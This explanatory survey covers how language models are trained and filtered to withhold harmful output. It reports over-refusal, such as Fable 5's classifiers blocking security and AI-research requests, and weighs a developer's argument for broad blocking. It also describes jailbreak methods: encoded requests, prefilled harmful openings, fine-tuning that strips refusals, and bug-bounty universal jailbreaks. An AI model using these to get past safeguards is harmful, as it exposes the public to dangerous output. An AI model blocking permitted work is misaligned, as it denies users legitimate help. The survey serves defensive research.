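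The small differences are less reliable because the language model that identified refusals was right about 95% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 refused three harmless prompts and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused seven, a gap that could come from that model's errors.

A low over-refusal score on FORTRESS is also weak evidence about a safety margin like Anthropic's, because the test's harmless prompts mostly ask for history or general education, while the requests in the margin are much closer to harmful ones. The test leaves out cyberattacks, partly because Knight and colleagues could not find an objective threshold of risk for them or separate harmful uses from legitimate ones.

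Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a newer measure, the Safety Index, on 1 December. It combines five evaluations, including versions of FORTRESS and of OR-Bench, another over-refusal test. The score is a weighted mean of the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless requests that it answers. The first share has more weight because the harms are serious.

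Any average of this kind can give the same score to a cautious model that annoys its users and a helpful one that produces more harmful output, so anyone choosing between them needs to see both rates.

Artificial Analysis limited the index to harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, where much depends on context. This makes the labels easier to defend, but it also makes the index of little use for questions about penetration testing or virology, where developers and users disagree most about what a model should refuse.

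### How wide the margin should be

Security specialists began complaining about Fable 5 within a day of its release. According to InternetUA's *Блокує безпечні промпти. Кіберфахівці оцінили роботу ШІ-моделі Fable від компанії Anthropic* (2026), Valentina Palmiotti of IBM's X-Force security team said the model rejected anything even indirectly related to cybersecurity, including a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche of the startup Tolmo found that asking for secure code got him switched to an older model.

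Anthropic lists secure coding as a benign use, so Suiche's complaint is about a classifier that failed to follow the policy. Better training could fix that failure. A penetration tester's complaint is different, because the policy requires the classifier to block penetration testing.

Researchers who build AI models objected to another set of limits, which restricted using Fable 5 to develop advanced language models. At first, users could not see when these safeguards were acting. Fortune (2026) reported that the critics included safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. The company apologised and made the safeguards visible, but warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Making safeguards visible also helps measure false positives, since users can't report those they don't know about.

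Knight and colleagues also object on safety grounds that very broad refusals can create a false sense of security by hiding weaknesses. If a model refuses every question about chemistry, its refusals don't show whether it can recognise a dangerous one.

Developers reply that missing a harmful request can be much worse than blocking a harmless one. Suppose that 100 of every million requests are harmful. A filter with a narrow margin stops 90 of them and blocks 0.5% of the harmless requests, or about 5,000. A filter with a wide margin stops 99 but blocks 5%, or about 50,000. The wide margin therefore blocks about 5,000 more harmless requests for each extra harmful one it stops. That would be absurd if the nine extra requests were for rude jokes, but it might be justified if one of them would have led to a working biological weapon. The fallback also makes wrongly blocking a request less serious,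 since the user still gets an answer from a weaker model.

Suiche himself accepted part of this argument. He thought it better for a company to start with very strict limits and loosen them over time than to let dangerous requests through by accident. Anthropic has since done roughly that. If its safeguards are as robust as it says, the large drops in blocking mean that a better classifier made much of the original margin unnecessary. But Anthropic did not yet have that classifier in June, so the drops do not show that it could have launched with a narrow margin then.

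## Training the model itself to withhold harmful output

A developer can use its written policy to train the model as well as the filter. A trained model can explain its refusal or offer something safer, and it keeps this training when someone runs a copy without the filters. But the training covers a limited set of examples, and the model has to apply it to anything a user might type.

### Example refusals and feedback

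The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning on example refusals. Each example pairs a harmful request with a refusal written by a person or another model. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens of the example refusal more probable. Some versions also make the tokens of a harmful answer to the same request less probable. Developers include harmless requests paired with ordinary answers to preserve the model's other abilities.

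Supervised fine-tuning gives the model only answers to copy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes its own answers and people say which ones they prefer. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. The first model then writes more answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for moving too far from the starting model helps keep the text readable. In the variant that uses AI feedback, such as Anthropic's Constitutional AI, another model compares the answers by following written principles.

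Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the reward model. Given a request x, a preferred answer a and a rejected answer b, it minimises

−log σ( β [ log(π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)) − log(π(b|x) / π₀(b|x)) ] ).

Here π is the probability under the model being trained, and π₀ is the probability under the starting model. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the model stays to the starting model. The loss falls when training raises the probability of a, relative to the starting model, more than it raises the probability of b.

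These methods work well on plainly worded requests. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested two open models, each with and without its developer's safety training, on 330 harmful requests. GPT-4 judged 68.6% of the answers from the base version of Llama-2-7B to be harmful, and none from the trained version. For Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 2.1% with the training.

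### Reasoning over the written policy

These methods use the policy only to produce or label examples, so the model learns the rules from those examples rather than from the policy's text. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach the text of the policy to reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer.

OpenAI first trained a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data. It then gave a model safety-related requests along with the relevant part of the policy, and recorded the reasoning and answers. A judge model with access to the policy removed poor examples. Next, OpenAI deleted the policy from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the remaining requests, reasoning and answers, so that it learned to recall the rules by itself. In a final round of reinforcement learning, a reward model with access to the policy scored the model's answers,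 and no stage required people to write or label answers by hand.

In OpenAI's published example, a user encodes a request for help in hiding from the police. The model, o1, decodes the request in its chain of thought, identifies the trick and works through the policy before refusing. OpenAI reported that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro and refused fewer harmless requests. The comparison can't show how much of this came from the method, because o1 differed from those models in other ways, including its ability to reason.

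Researchers have since tried the approach on open models. *STAR-1* (2025) used about 1,000 training examples and added concrete policies for eight categories of harm, which earlier studies had left out. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) examined student models that learn from the written reasoning of a stronger teacher model. Larger teachers produced fewer harmful answers for the students to learn from. The study traced unsafe behaviour in the students to their base models, which suggests that learning to reason about a policy does not fully replace earlier behaviour.

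### Safe answers in place of refusals

OpenAI used deliberative alignment to train o3 either to comply with a request or to refuse it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) showed how this could go wrong, using two requests for the same technical details about setting off a firework material from a distance. The model answered the neutrally worded request in full and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious. Its response depended on the user's apparent intent, although the information would be equally dangerous either way.

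OpenAI's replacement, safe completion, trains the model to consider what its answer would make possible. The fine-tuning examples show three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. In the reinforcement learning stage, each response gets a reward

r = h × s,

where h is a score for helpfulness and s a score for compliance with the policy, both between 0 and 1. Serious violations get an s of 0 and minor ones something in between.

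Suppose a reader asks the library's chatbot who killed the colonel. Naming the niece is very helpful (h = 1) but breaks the rule (s = 0), so the reward is 1 × 0 = 0. A refusal is safe but not very helpful, and might earn 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. A list of the clues up to the reader's current chapter might earn 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. The model can therefore earn a high reward on a forbidden request by offering something the rule allows.

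OpenAI also had to rewrite its policy. The old rules on crime required the model to refuse any request that came too close to asking for instructions. Under the new rules, the model must not give a response that would materially lower the barrier to harmful action. It may outline common methods of car theft, for example, but not explain how to carry them out. If the user states an intention to do harm, the model should refuse to give even the outline.

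To isolate the effect of the training, Yuan and colleagues built two versions of a smaller reasoning model that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which was trained with safe completion but differed from o3 in other ways. Each model gave four answers to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, and a reasoning model graded the answers.

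In the controlled pair, safe completion made answers to dual-use requests safer and left overall safety about the same on clearly harmless and clearly malicious requests. Safety fell slightly on malicious requests about crime, though the extra failures were probably minor. Among safe answers to malicious requests, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale, partly because the scale gives a bare refusal the lowest mark and so favours the behaviour that the new training rewards.

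Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared two models' answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% for its refusal-trained counterpart. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's answer more helpful in 30%, with the rest tied.

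Failures also became less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. But no red team adapted these prompts to each model, so the results are weak evidence of how either model performs under determined attack.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work on safe and informative responses. It proposes a compromise in which the model still refuses but adds an explanation and constructive alternatives.

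### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training adds the attacker to the training process. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, state its goal as a min-max objective, which in slightly simpler notation is

min_θ E_x [ max_{x′ ∈ A(x)} p_θ(x, x′) ].

Here x is a harmful request, A(x) is the set of ways an attacker could reword or disguise it, and θ is the model's weights. p_θ(x, x′) is the probability that the model, given the disguised version x′, writes an answer that helps with x. The "max" selects the disguise that works best for the attacker. E_x averages over harmful requests, and the "min" finds the weights that make that average as small as possible.

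Suppose a reader knows three ways to ask the library's chatbot who the murderer is, and they work 1%, 3% and 40% of the time. The average success rate is about 15%, but the reader can choose the method that works 40% of the time, so training should aim to lower that rate. Once training has cut it to 2%, the highest rate of the three is 3%, and the search for more effective methods begins again.

Nobody can check every disguise, so an attack program searches for ones that work, and the developer fine-tunes the model to refuse them, much as Redwood Research retrained its injury classifier on each round of attacks. The search takes a lot of computation because the program can't change a word by a small amount to see whether that helps, so it has to try many candidates and run the model on each. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent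 Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, calculated that one such method used over 6,500 times as much computation as plain refusal training.

They reduced the cost by attacking the model's activations, the numbers it computes as text passes through its layers. A program can change these by tiny amounts and calculate which change would do the most damage. The training data pair each harmful request with a harmful answer and a refusal. Each round has two steps:

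- attack: choose δ to minimise L(harmful answer | x, δ), keeping δ within a set size
- defence: choose θ to minimise L(refusal | x, δ)

Here δ is the disturbance that the attack adds to the activations, and L is a loss that is high when the model assigns a low probability to the given answer. So the attack pushes the activations towards the harmful answer, and training teaches the model to refuse despite this.

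On Llama-3-8B, Sheshadri and colleagues combined this with similar attacks on the model's input layer. When an attacker with access to the weights searched for text that would break the model, the success rate was 19.7% for the original model, 3.9% after further refusal training and 0.9% after the combined method. The combined method used nine times as much computation as refusal training, and accuracy on a broad test of knowledge fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. The reported success rates are probably too high, because in some cases most of the successes counted by the automatic judge may have been false. The team could still break the trained model by hand.

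Circuit breakers, another 2024 method, have no attacker in the training loop. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, reasoned that attacks vary endlessly but all have to lead the model through the internal states that produce harmful text. They therefore tried to disrupt those states. One dataset contained harmful answers, and the other contained ordinary conversations and refusals that the model should keep. If a₀ is the original model's activation on some text and a is the activation of the model in training, the two losses are

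rerouting loss = max(0, cos(a, a₀)) on harmful text,
retention loss = ‖a − a₀‖ on everything else.

The cosine, cos, is 1 when two activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The first loss therefore turns the model's activations on harmful text away from their original direction, which usually makes the output break down. The second loss keeps the activations on other text as they were. Training starts with all the weight on the first loss and gradually shifts it until the two losses have equal weight.

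Circuit-breaker training reduced one Mistral model's average rate of harmful compliance from 76.7% to 9.8% over ten tests, nine of them attacks. A version of Mistral adversarially trained on prompts still complied 31.7% of the time. It also scored lower for conversation, at 6.00 out of 10, compared with 7.53 for the circuit-breaker model and 7.60 for the original. One of the nine attacks directly alters the numbers into which the model converts its input tokens, which an ordinary user cannot do. The low success rate for that attack was probably an underestimate, since a modified attack of the same kind succeeded every time in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024).

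### Attacker and defender in one game

Developers usually alternate between improving the attack and retraining the model. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvGame, which instead trains an attacker model and a defender model at the same time. The attacker writes two new versions of a harmful or harmless request, and the defender answers each version twice. A third model compares the answers and picks winners, and both the attacker and the defender learn from these comparisons through a form of DPO.

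The attacker is rewarded when a harmful request gets a helpful answer or a harmless one gets a deflection. The defender is rewarded for deflecting harmful requests and answering harmless ones helpfully, so training discourages over-refusal as well as harmful answers. If the attacker were instead rewarded whenever the defender did badly, it could win by making the defender write gibberish. The judge also checks that the attacker has kept the meaning of the original request.

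Paulus and colleagues compared the result with the original model and with Self-RedTeam, an earlier method in which one model plays both roles. The figures below are percentages for Qwen2.5-7B. Lower is better except in the last row.

| Test | Original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of stored attacks, HarmBench | 31.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 |
| Success of stored attacks, WildJailbreak | 69.6 | 41.1 | 8.5 |
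| Success of an adaptive attacker who sees only answers | 45.0 | 37.2 | 7.2 |
| Success of an adaptive attacker who has the weights | 61.6 | 23.4 | 25.3 |
| Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | 100.0 | 98.4 | 94.4 |

AdvGame did much worse against the attacker with access to the model's weights, whose method produces unreadable strings. The attacker in the game writes ordinary language, so the defender wasn't trained against such strings.

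Over-refusal was worse on the other model, Llama-3.1-8B, and was a serious drawback despite its safety scores. The share of harmless WildJailbreak requests it answered fell from 98.8% to 69.9%, although it answered slightly more of the harmless prompts in XSTest than before.

The team also removed parts of the method one at a time. With an attacker that never improved, the success rate of stored WildJailbreak attacks on Qwen rose from 8.5% to 16.6%. It rose to 30.8% when the judge scored each answer separately instead of comparing two, and to 49.5% when the current models generated the practice data instead of a running average of their recent versions. Comparing answers and using the averaged models therefore each mattered more than having an attacker that learns, at least on this test.

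### Why refusals fail

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two explanations for the failure of safety training. The first, "competing objectives", is that training gives a model several goals, including following instructions and continuing text plausibly, and an attacker can write a prompt that sets these against the goal of refusing. The second, "mismatched generalization", is that safety training covers a narrower range of text than pretraining, so a model may understand a request in a form that it has never learned to refuse.

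They tested the idea on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 with 32 requests based on the developers' own red-teaming. To test for competing objectives, they added harmless-looking instructions that were hard to follow while refusing. With one such attack, GPT-4 gave forbidden answers to seven requests (22%), but to only two (6%) when neutral wording replaced the crucial part. With another, it gave them to eight (25%), but to none when they reversed the instructions. Claude gave no forbidden answers to either version of the first attack, so the evidence for that attack comes only from GPT-4.

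For the second explanation, the team put the requests into an unusual encoding. GPT-4 gave forbidden answers to 34% of them, and the less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo to 3%. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was low mostly because it couldn't read the encoding, and 91% of its responses were too unclear to classify. So GPT-4's greater capability gave it a weakness that the smaller model did not have.

Training a model to resist one family of attacks did little to protect it from the rest. Claude seemed to have been trained against harmful role play and refused every attack of that kind, but for each of the 32 requests, at least one of 28 attacks worked on each model. The team counted any answer on the forbidden topic as a success, whether or not it was accurate. They also had no access to the training data, so their evidence for the two explanations is indirect.

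Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. Deliberative alignment partly achieves this, because the model uses the same ability to decode a disguised request and to check it against the policy. The mismatch remains, though, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports that attacks a model can resist individually may succeed when combined, because the combination goes beyond what its safety training covered.

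A third explanation, suggested by Qi and colleagues, is that safety training mainly changes the first few words of an answer. The safety-trained Llama-2-7B began its answers to 96.1% of the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they made the base model, which had no safety training, start its answers with a stock refusal and continue from there, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The base model had already learned in pretraining that text that starts with a refusal usually continues as one.

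They then reversed the test by starting the trained model's answer with the opening of a harmful one. The model went on to give harmful content in 42.1% of cases when the opening was five tokens long, and in 57.0% when it was 40. They also compared the next-token probabilities of the trained and base models along harmful answers, and found most of the difference in the first few tokens.

A little probability explains how training can end up like this. The probability of a harmful answer is

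P(answer) = P(first token) × P(rest | first token).

If training makes the model very unlikely to start a harmful answer, the overall probability of harmful output is close to zero and the model looks safe. But the probability that it continues a harmful answer once started can stay near 1. Ordinary training data do little to lower that probability, because people don't naturally write answers that start to help with a crime and then refuse. Reinforcement learning also does little to lower it, because a model that almost always opens with a refusal rarely produces the harmful openings that would be penalized.

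Qi and colleagues supplied the missing examples. They took 256 harmful requests and, in half of the training cases, placed up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal. Fine-tuning then taught the model to switch from the harmful answer to the refusal. The rate of harmful answers after a 40-token harmful opening fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The success rate of an attack that used the model's weights to search for effective text fell by half, to 18.4%. The model's general helpfulness hardly changed.

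Later work has tried to extend the refusal deeper into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that training in stages suppressed harmful tokens about three times as strongly as standard DPO overall, and still 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) suggests that a model's activations contain more information about whether an answer is harmful than its output shows. Researchers took the marker that normally opens the model's turn and inserted it partway through an answer. The activations at that point clearly separated harmful answers from harmless ones, and the separation grew as the answer went on.

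Adversarial training can have the same weakness if it teaches only stock refusals to attacked prompts. Akhondzadeh and colleagues proved that two models can have the same training loss even though one always recovers from a harmful opening and the other never does. The proof assumes that training at one point in an answer has no effect elsewhere, which is not true of real networks. However, they also found this weakness in practice, in a model with strong adversarial training that refused at the start but often complied or produced broken text after a harmful opening.

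Their own method, adversarial self-distillation, uses two copies of the model. The student receives the attacked prompt and generates an answer. The teacher receives the original request, sometimes with an added instruction to refuse, and can recognise the request as harmful. When the student's answer is harmful, training moves its next-token probabilities towards the teacher's at each token. This teaches the student to recover from its own mistakes. Training also includes harmless prompts to limit side effects. On two models, attacks succeeded less often than they did with the previous best method, and the trained model recovered more often from harmful openings of every length tested. It still refused too many harmless requests.

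### Removing refusals with further training

Earlier researchers likened fine-tuning to a thin wrapper around abilities that remain in the model, and anyone with the weights can remove it by training the model further. When Qi and colleagues trained the safe version of Llama-2-7B on a small set of harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six updates to the weights. This training again changed the first few tokens of the model's answers the most.

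Refusals can also disappear by accident. After ordinary training to summarise conversations, the same model gave harmful answers 23.4% of the time. Gemma's rate barely changed, at 2.0%, so the size of the effect depends on the model.

The team prevented most of the damage by penalising changes to the first five tokens of an answer. With this constraint, training on harmful examples raised Llama's rate to only 4.6%, and training on the summaries raised it to 3.2%. A company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its own servers could impose the constraint, but customers might get less benefit from harmless training. After training on maths problems, Llama's accuracy was 37.4% with the constraint and 41.7% without it. The constraint gives no protection once the weights are public, because anyone training the model can leave it out.

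Researchers have tried to make models keep refusing harmful requests even after an attacker trains them further. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers could consistently undo the existing techniques within several hundred training steps, and often far fewer.

### Leaving dangerous material out of pretraining

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep the model from learning the dangerous material at all. They used biology facts related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in themselves, so they could publish the research safely.

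Their filter has two stages. A program first searches each document for technical terms from a list that a language model compiled from 24,453 scientific documents. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the training data without further checks. This stage clears over 90% of documents and takes almost no computation. A small classifier then scores the rest and removes those it rates as risky. The whole process added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

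The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. The strictest filter did not use the classifier and removed every document with two or more listed terms. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. A milder filter used the classifier in the final phase and removed 4.96% of the documents in that phase.

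It was hard to measure how much the filtered models knew, because always choosing the longest answer on the standard multiple-choice test scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they measured the probability the model assigned to each answer without showing it the alternatives. On that test, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not clearly decline.

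The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of hostile training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. Models with the best existing safeguards withstood less than a tenth as much. Training on unrelated text did not restore the missing knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breakers.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that ten thousand training steps is not many in absolute terms. Each attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and an attacker could run it for longer. They expect good training text to be harder to get than computing time. The research dataset and accompanying tests cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. It is still unknown how much of it an attacker would need.

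Filtering does not stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When the team put the relevant passage in the prompt, the filtered models could answer questions about it. Adding circuit breakers prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood hostile training followed by the same kind of prompt. An attacker who already has the passage may not gain much from the model, though a model that can search for sources itself would save the attacker some work.

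The team also tried training models on invented documents containing false biology. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the test. The documents may have made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

Filtering pretraining data seems to work better for removing facts than for preventing harmful behaviour. Other researchers who filtered out toxic and generally harmful text found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to attack, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that explaining a laboratory technique requires exact information found in a small number of documents, whereas being abusive or agreeing to help with a crime takes no special knowledge. If they are right, filtering can't replace training a model in how to respond.

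Nobody has publicly shown how well filtering harmful content out of pretraining data works on a leading model. The models tested were small and had less training than others of their size. By 2025, several large developers had said they do such filtering, but they had not published precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result.

Filtering also takes knowledge away from legitimate users, such as vaccine researchers. For models that run only on the developer's servers, O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping the sensitive material in a separate database that the model can access when serving users the developer trusts.

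## Filtering requests and responses with separate classifiers

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and check its inputs and outputs. Anthropic's researchers first fine-tuned models to resist attacks that had already succeeded, but the resistance did not reliably carry over to new settings, for example from ordinary text to computer code, so they built filters instead. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes these filters.

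The filters were meant to stop universal jailbreaks that help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues reasoned that a novice would need detailed and reliably correct help with the many steps of such a project, because novices can't tell good instructions from bad ones.

### From written rules to training examples

The constitution behind these classifiers lists harmful topics and harmless ones. In the version for chemical weapons, the harmful list covers obtaining, producing and delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals, and evading suppliers' checks. The harmless list includes school chemistry, cooking and cleaning products. It also includes hacking and forging identity documents, because this classifier is supposed to ignore every danger except chemical weapons.

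A helpful-only model, which is a version of Claude without the training to refuse, writes requests on all these topics and then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals, because the classifier would otherwise be trained on refusals labelled as harmful answers. Programs then augment the data by adding translations, paraphrases and versions written in the style of known jailbreaks. The researchers also add ordinary harmless conversations collected from contractors.

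More attack data did not always help. For an early prototype, the researchers had a model invent new jailbreaks and added them to the training data. They left this material out of the next version because its supposedly harmless examples were so close to the forbidden topics that they made the distinction between harmless and harmful less clear.

The harmless list helped the classifiers catch attacks as well as spare ordinary users. In one comparison, including examples made from it improved their detection of attacks by over 40%. If the library's filter, for example, can't tell a question about the colonel's will from a question about his killer, the staff have to raise the threshold until the questions about the will get through, which also lets through many questions about the killer.

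### Stopping an answer midway

The input classifier reads the whole request. The output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it, because chatbots show their text token by token and users would dislike waiting for a check at the end. It therefore has to estimate, from the part written so far, whether the complete answer will be harmful. Its training minimises

λ × L + Σ BCE(y, pₜ),

where the sum runs over every token position t in the answer. The label y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and pₜ is the classifier's estimate after t tokens. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is −log pₜ for a harmful answer and −log(1 − pₜ) for a harmless one, so it is large when the classifier is confidently wrong. L is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token. It keeps the classifier from drifting too far from the language model it started as, and λ sets how much it counts.

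The system can't resume an answer after stopping it. If the scores for four successive tokens are 0.05, 0.10, 0.60 and 0.20 and the threshold is 0.5, the system stops the answer at the third token. The user never sees the fourth, even though it would have lowered the score to 0.20. Sharma and colleagues accounted for this in training by gradually replacing pₜ with the highest estimate so far.

When the classifier stops an answer midway, the user has already seen the first part. To measure how often that part is harmful, the researchers took about 10,000 answers to attack prompts and cut each blocked one at the token where the classifier would have stopped it. A language model flagged 117 of the shortened answers, about 1.2% of all attempts, as already containing something harmful.

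### The prototype under attack

The prototype guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with classifiers made from the same model. Anthropic ran a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for the weaknesses they report, through the company HackerOne. It invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively participated. They included academics, professional red-teamers and newcomers, and they knew how the system was built. Each tried to find one method that would get the model to answer ten forbidden questions, and a report could earn up to $15,000. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of a helpful-only model's answer.

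Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs that the participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The paper's abstract cautiously uses the low end of that range, "over 3,000 hours". Even this may be too high, because the researchers calibrated the estimate with participants' self-reported hours.

None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six at the half-detail standard, and none answered more than five in as much detail as the helpful-only model. One report seemed at first to contain a universal jailbreak, but its apparent success came from an error in the software around the output classifier, which let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

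The researchers then replayed a random tenth of the participants' prompts against different combinations of defences. The attacks succeeded about 16% of the time on the helpful-only model and 14% on the model with its usual safety training. An input classifier cut the success rate to 2%, and both classifiers together cut it to 0.5%. The 16% rate is low for a model with no safeguards because many participants had softened their questions to get them past the filters, and the softened questions often no longer drew out the harmful details.

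To provide this protection, the prototype would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, which no company would accept. Like Redwood Research's very strict threshold, it showed what a filter can stop when false positives hardly matter.

### Does a partial jailbreak count?

The blogger Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the target. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps.

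Sharma and colleagues' case for their target rests on a simple model of a project in which every step must succeed. With an unrestricted model's help, each step has a 95% chance of success. Behind the classifiers, based on their best attacker's combined results, they assumed a 60% chance of getting full detail and a 40% chance of getting half the detail, which gives only a 50% chance of completing the step. The average chance per step is then

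0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77.

For a project of 50 steps, the chance of finishing is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, without the classifiers and 0.77⁵⁰, or about 2 in a million, with them. The classifiers therefore reduce the chance by a factor of about 36,000. The paper's simulation gives a median factor of about 100,000. For a project of five steps, the chance falls only from 77% to 27%. So Willison's objection is strongest for harms that take a few good answers, and weakest for the long laboratory projects that Anthropic had in mind.

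The model assumes that the steps are independent and that nobody recovers from a mistake. Real attackers can ask follow-up questions and try again, which would reduce the classifiers' advantage. The researchers call the model illustrative, and the exact multiples deserve little weight.

### A version cheap enough to use

For a practical version, the team built the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, wrote a longer list of harmless topics, and narrowed the harmful list to chemical weapons. They used the system to guard a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and tested it on 10,000 attack prompts that programs had assembled from known jailbreak methods and some new ones. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post accompanying the paper, 86% of the prompts succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them.

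In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The increase was not statistically significant. Running the classifiers increased the computation required by 23.7%.

Refusals rose only slightly, partly because the rules were narrow. When the team applied the same improved methods to the broader constitution from the bug bounty, the classifiers wrongly blocked about 1.74% of traffic. That is far below 44%, but more than four times the figure Anthropic publicised.

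### The public challenge

Prompts assembled by a program don't change in response to being blocked by a filter, so from 3 to 10 February 2025 Anthropic let anyone attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by the new classifiers. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, one at a time. They could see whether an automatic grader had passed each answer.

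Anthropic counted 339 participants, who had more than 300,000 chats with the system and spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants, one of them a team of two, did so during the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of the four had used a universal jailbreak. A second came close, but had to change the method for some questions and supply parts of one answer. The company announced prizes on the third day of the challenge and paid the four winners $55,000.

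Two features of the challenge made it easier than a real attack. The grader gave instant feedback, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to follow the instructions to learn whether they were right. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could investigate accounts that repeatedly triggered the classifiers and retrain them when it found a weakness.

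Even so, motivated people found a universal jailbreak for the practical version in less than a week. The earlier results did not cover this case, because the bug bounty tested a much stricter system and the 4.4% figure came from automated attacks.

### Judging the whole exchange

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) starts from a weakness in the original design. The output classifier read the answer without the request, so it could miss answers that look harmless on their own but are harmful as replies to the request. Suppose a reader asks the library's chatbot, "Is the killer the woman who keeps bees?" and it answers "Yes." The chatbot has given away the ending, but the classifier can't detect this from the word "Yes" alone.

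Attackers had learned to exploit this gap by making the connection between request and answer hard to spot. Their methods often made the model less capable. Anthropic found that some of these methods lowered the model's score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 74% to as low as 32%. But the loss varied a great deal between methods, so an attacker might find one that weakens the model only slightly.

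The new exchange classifier reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. In tests, it cut the rate at which human red-teamers found serious weaknesses by more than half. It also increased the compute needed for filtering by 50%, and the earlier system already used a lot.

### A cheap first stage

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running a large classifier on all of them wastes computation. A cascade runs a small classifier on every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to the large classifier.

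Suppose the first stage costs 1 unit per exchange and the second costs 50, and the first stage escalates 5% of traffic. The average cost is

1 + 0.05 × 50 = 3.5,

compared with 50 for running the second stage on everything, a saving of about 14 times. If the first stage became more suspicious and escalated 20% of traffic, the average would rise to 11.

False alarms at the first stage cost money, but users don't notice most of them because the second stage clears the exchange before anything is blocked. The developer can therefore set a low threshold for escalation. Misses are more serious because the second stage never examines what the first stage lets through. If each stage catches 95% of the harmful exchanges that reach it, the cascade catches 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%.

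### Reading the model's activations

The first stage can be cheaper still if it reuses the activations that the guarded model computes anyway. A linear probe is a very small classifier that takes a weighted sum of these numbers:

zₜ = w · aₜ + b,  pₜ = σ(zₜ).

Here aₜ is the list of activations at token t, w is a list of learned weights, one for each activation, and b is a learned constant. The function σ turns the score zₜ into a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful.

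Researchers first used probes to find out what information a model holds in its different layers. They have since adapted probes to monitor for harmful requests and signs of deception, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). An earlier study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that linear probes performed as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model, with almost no extra computation.

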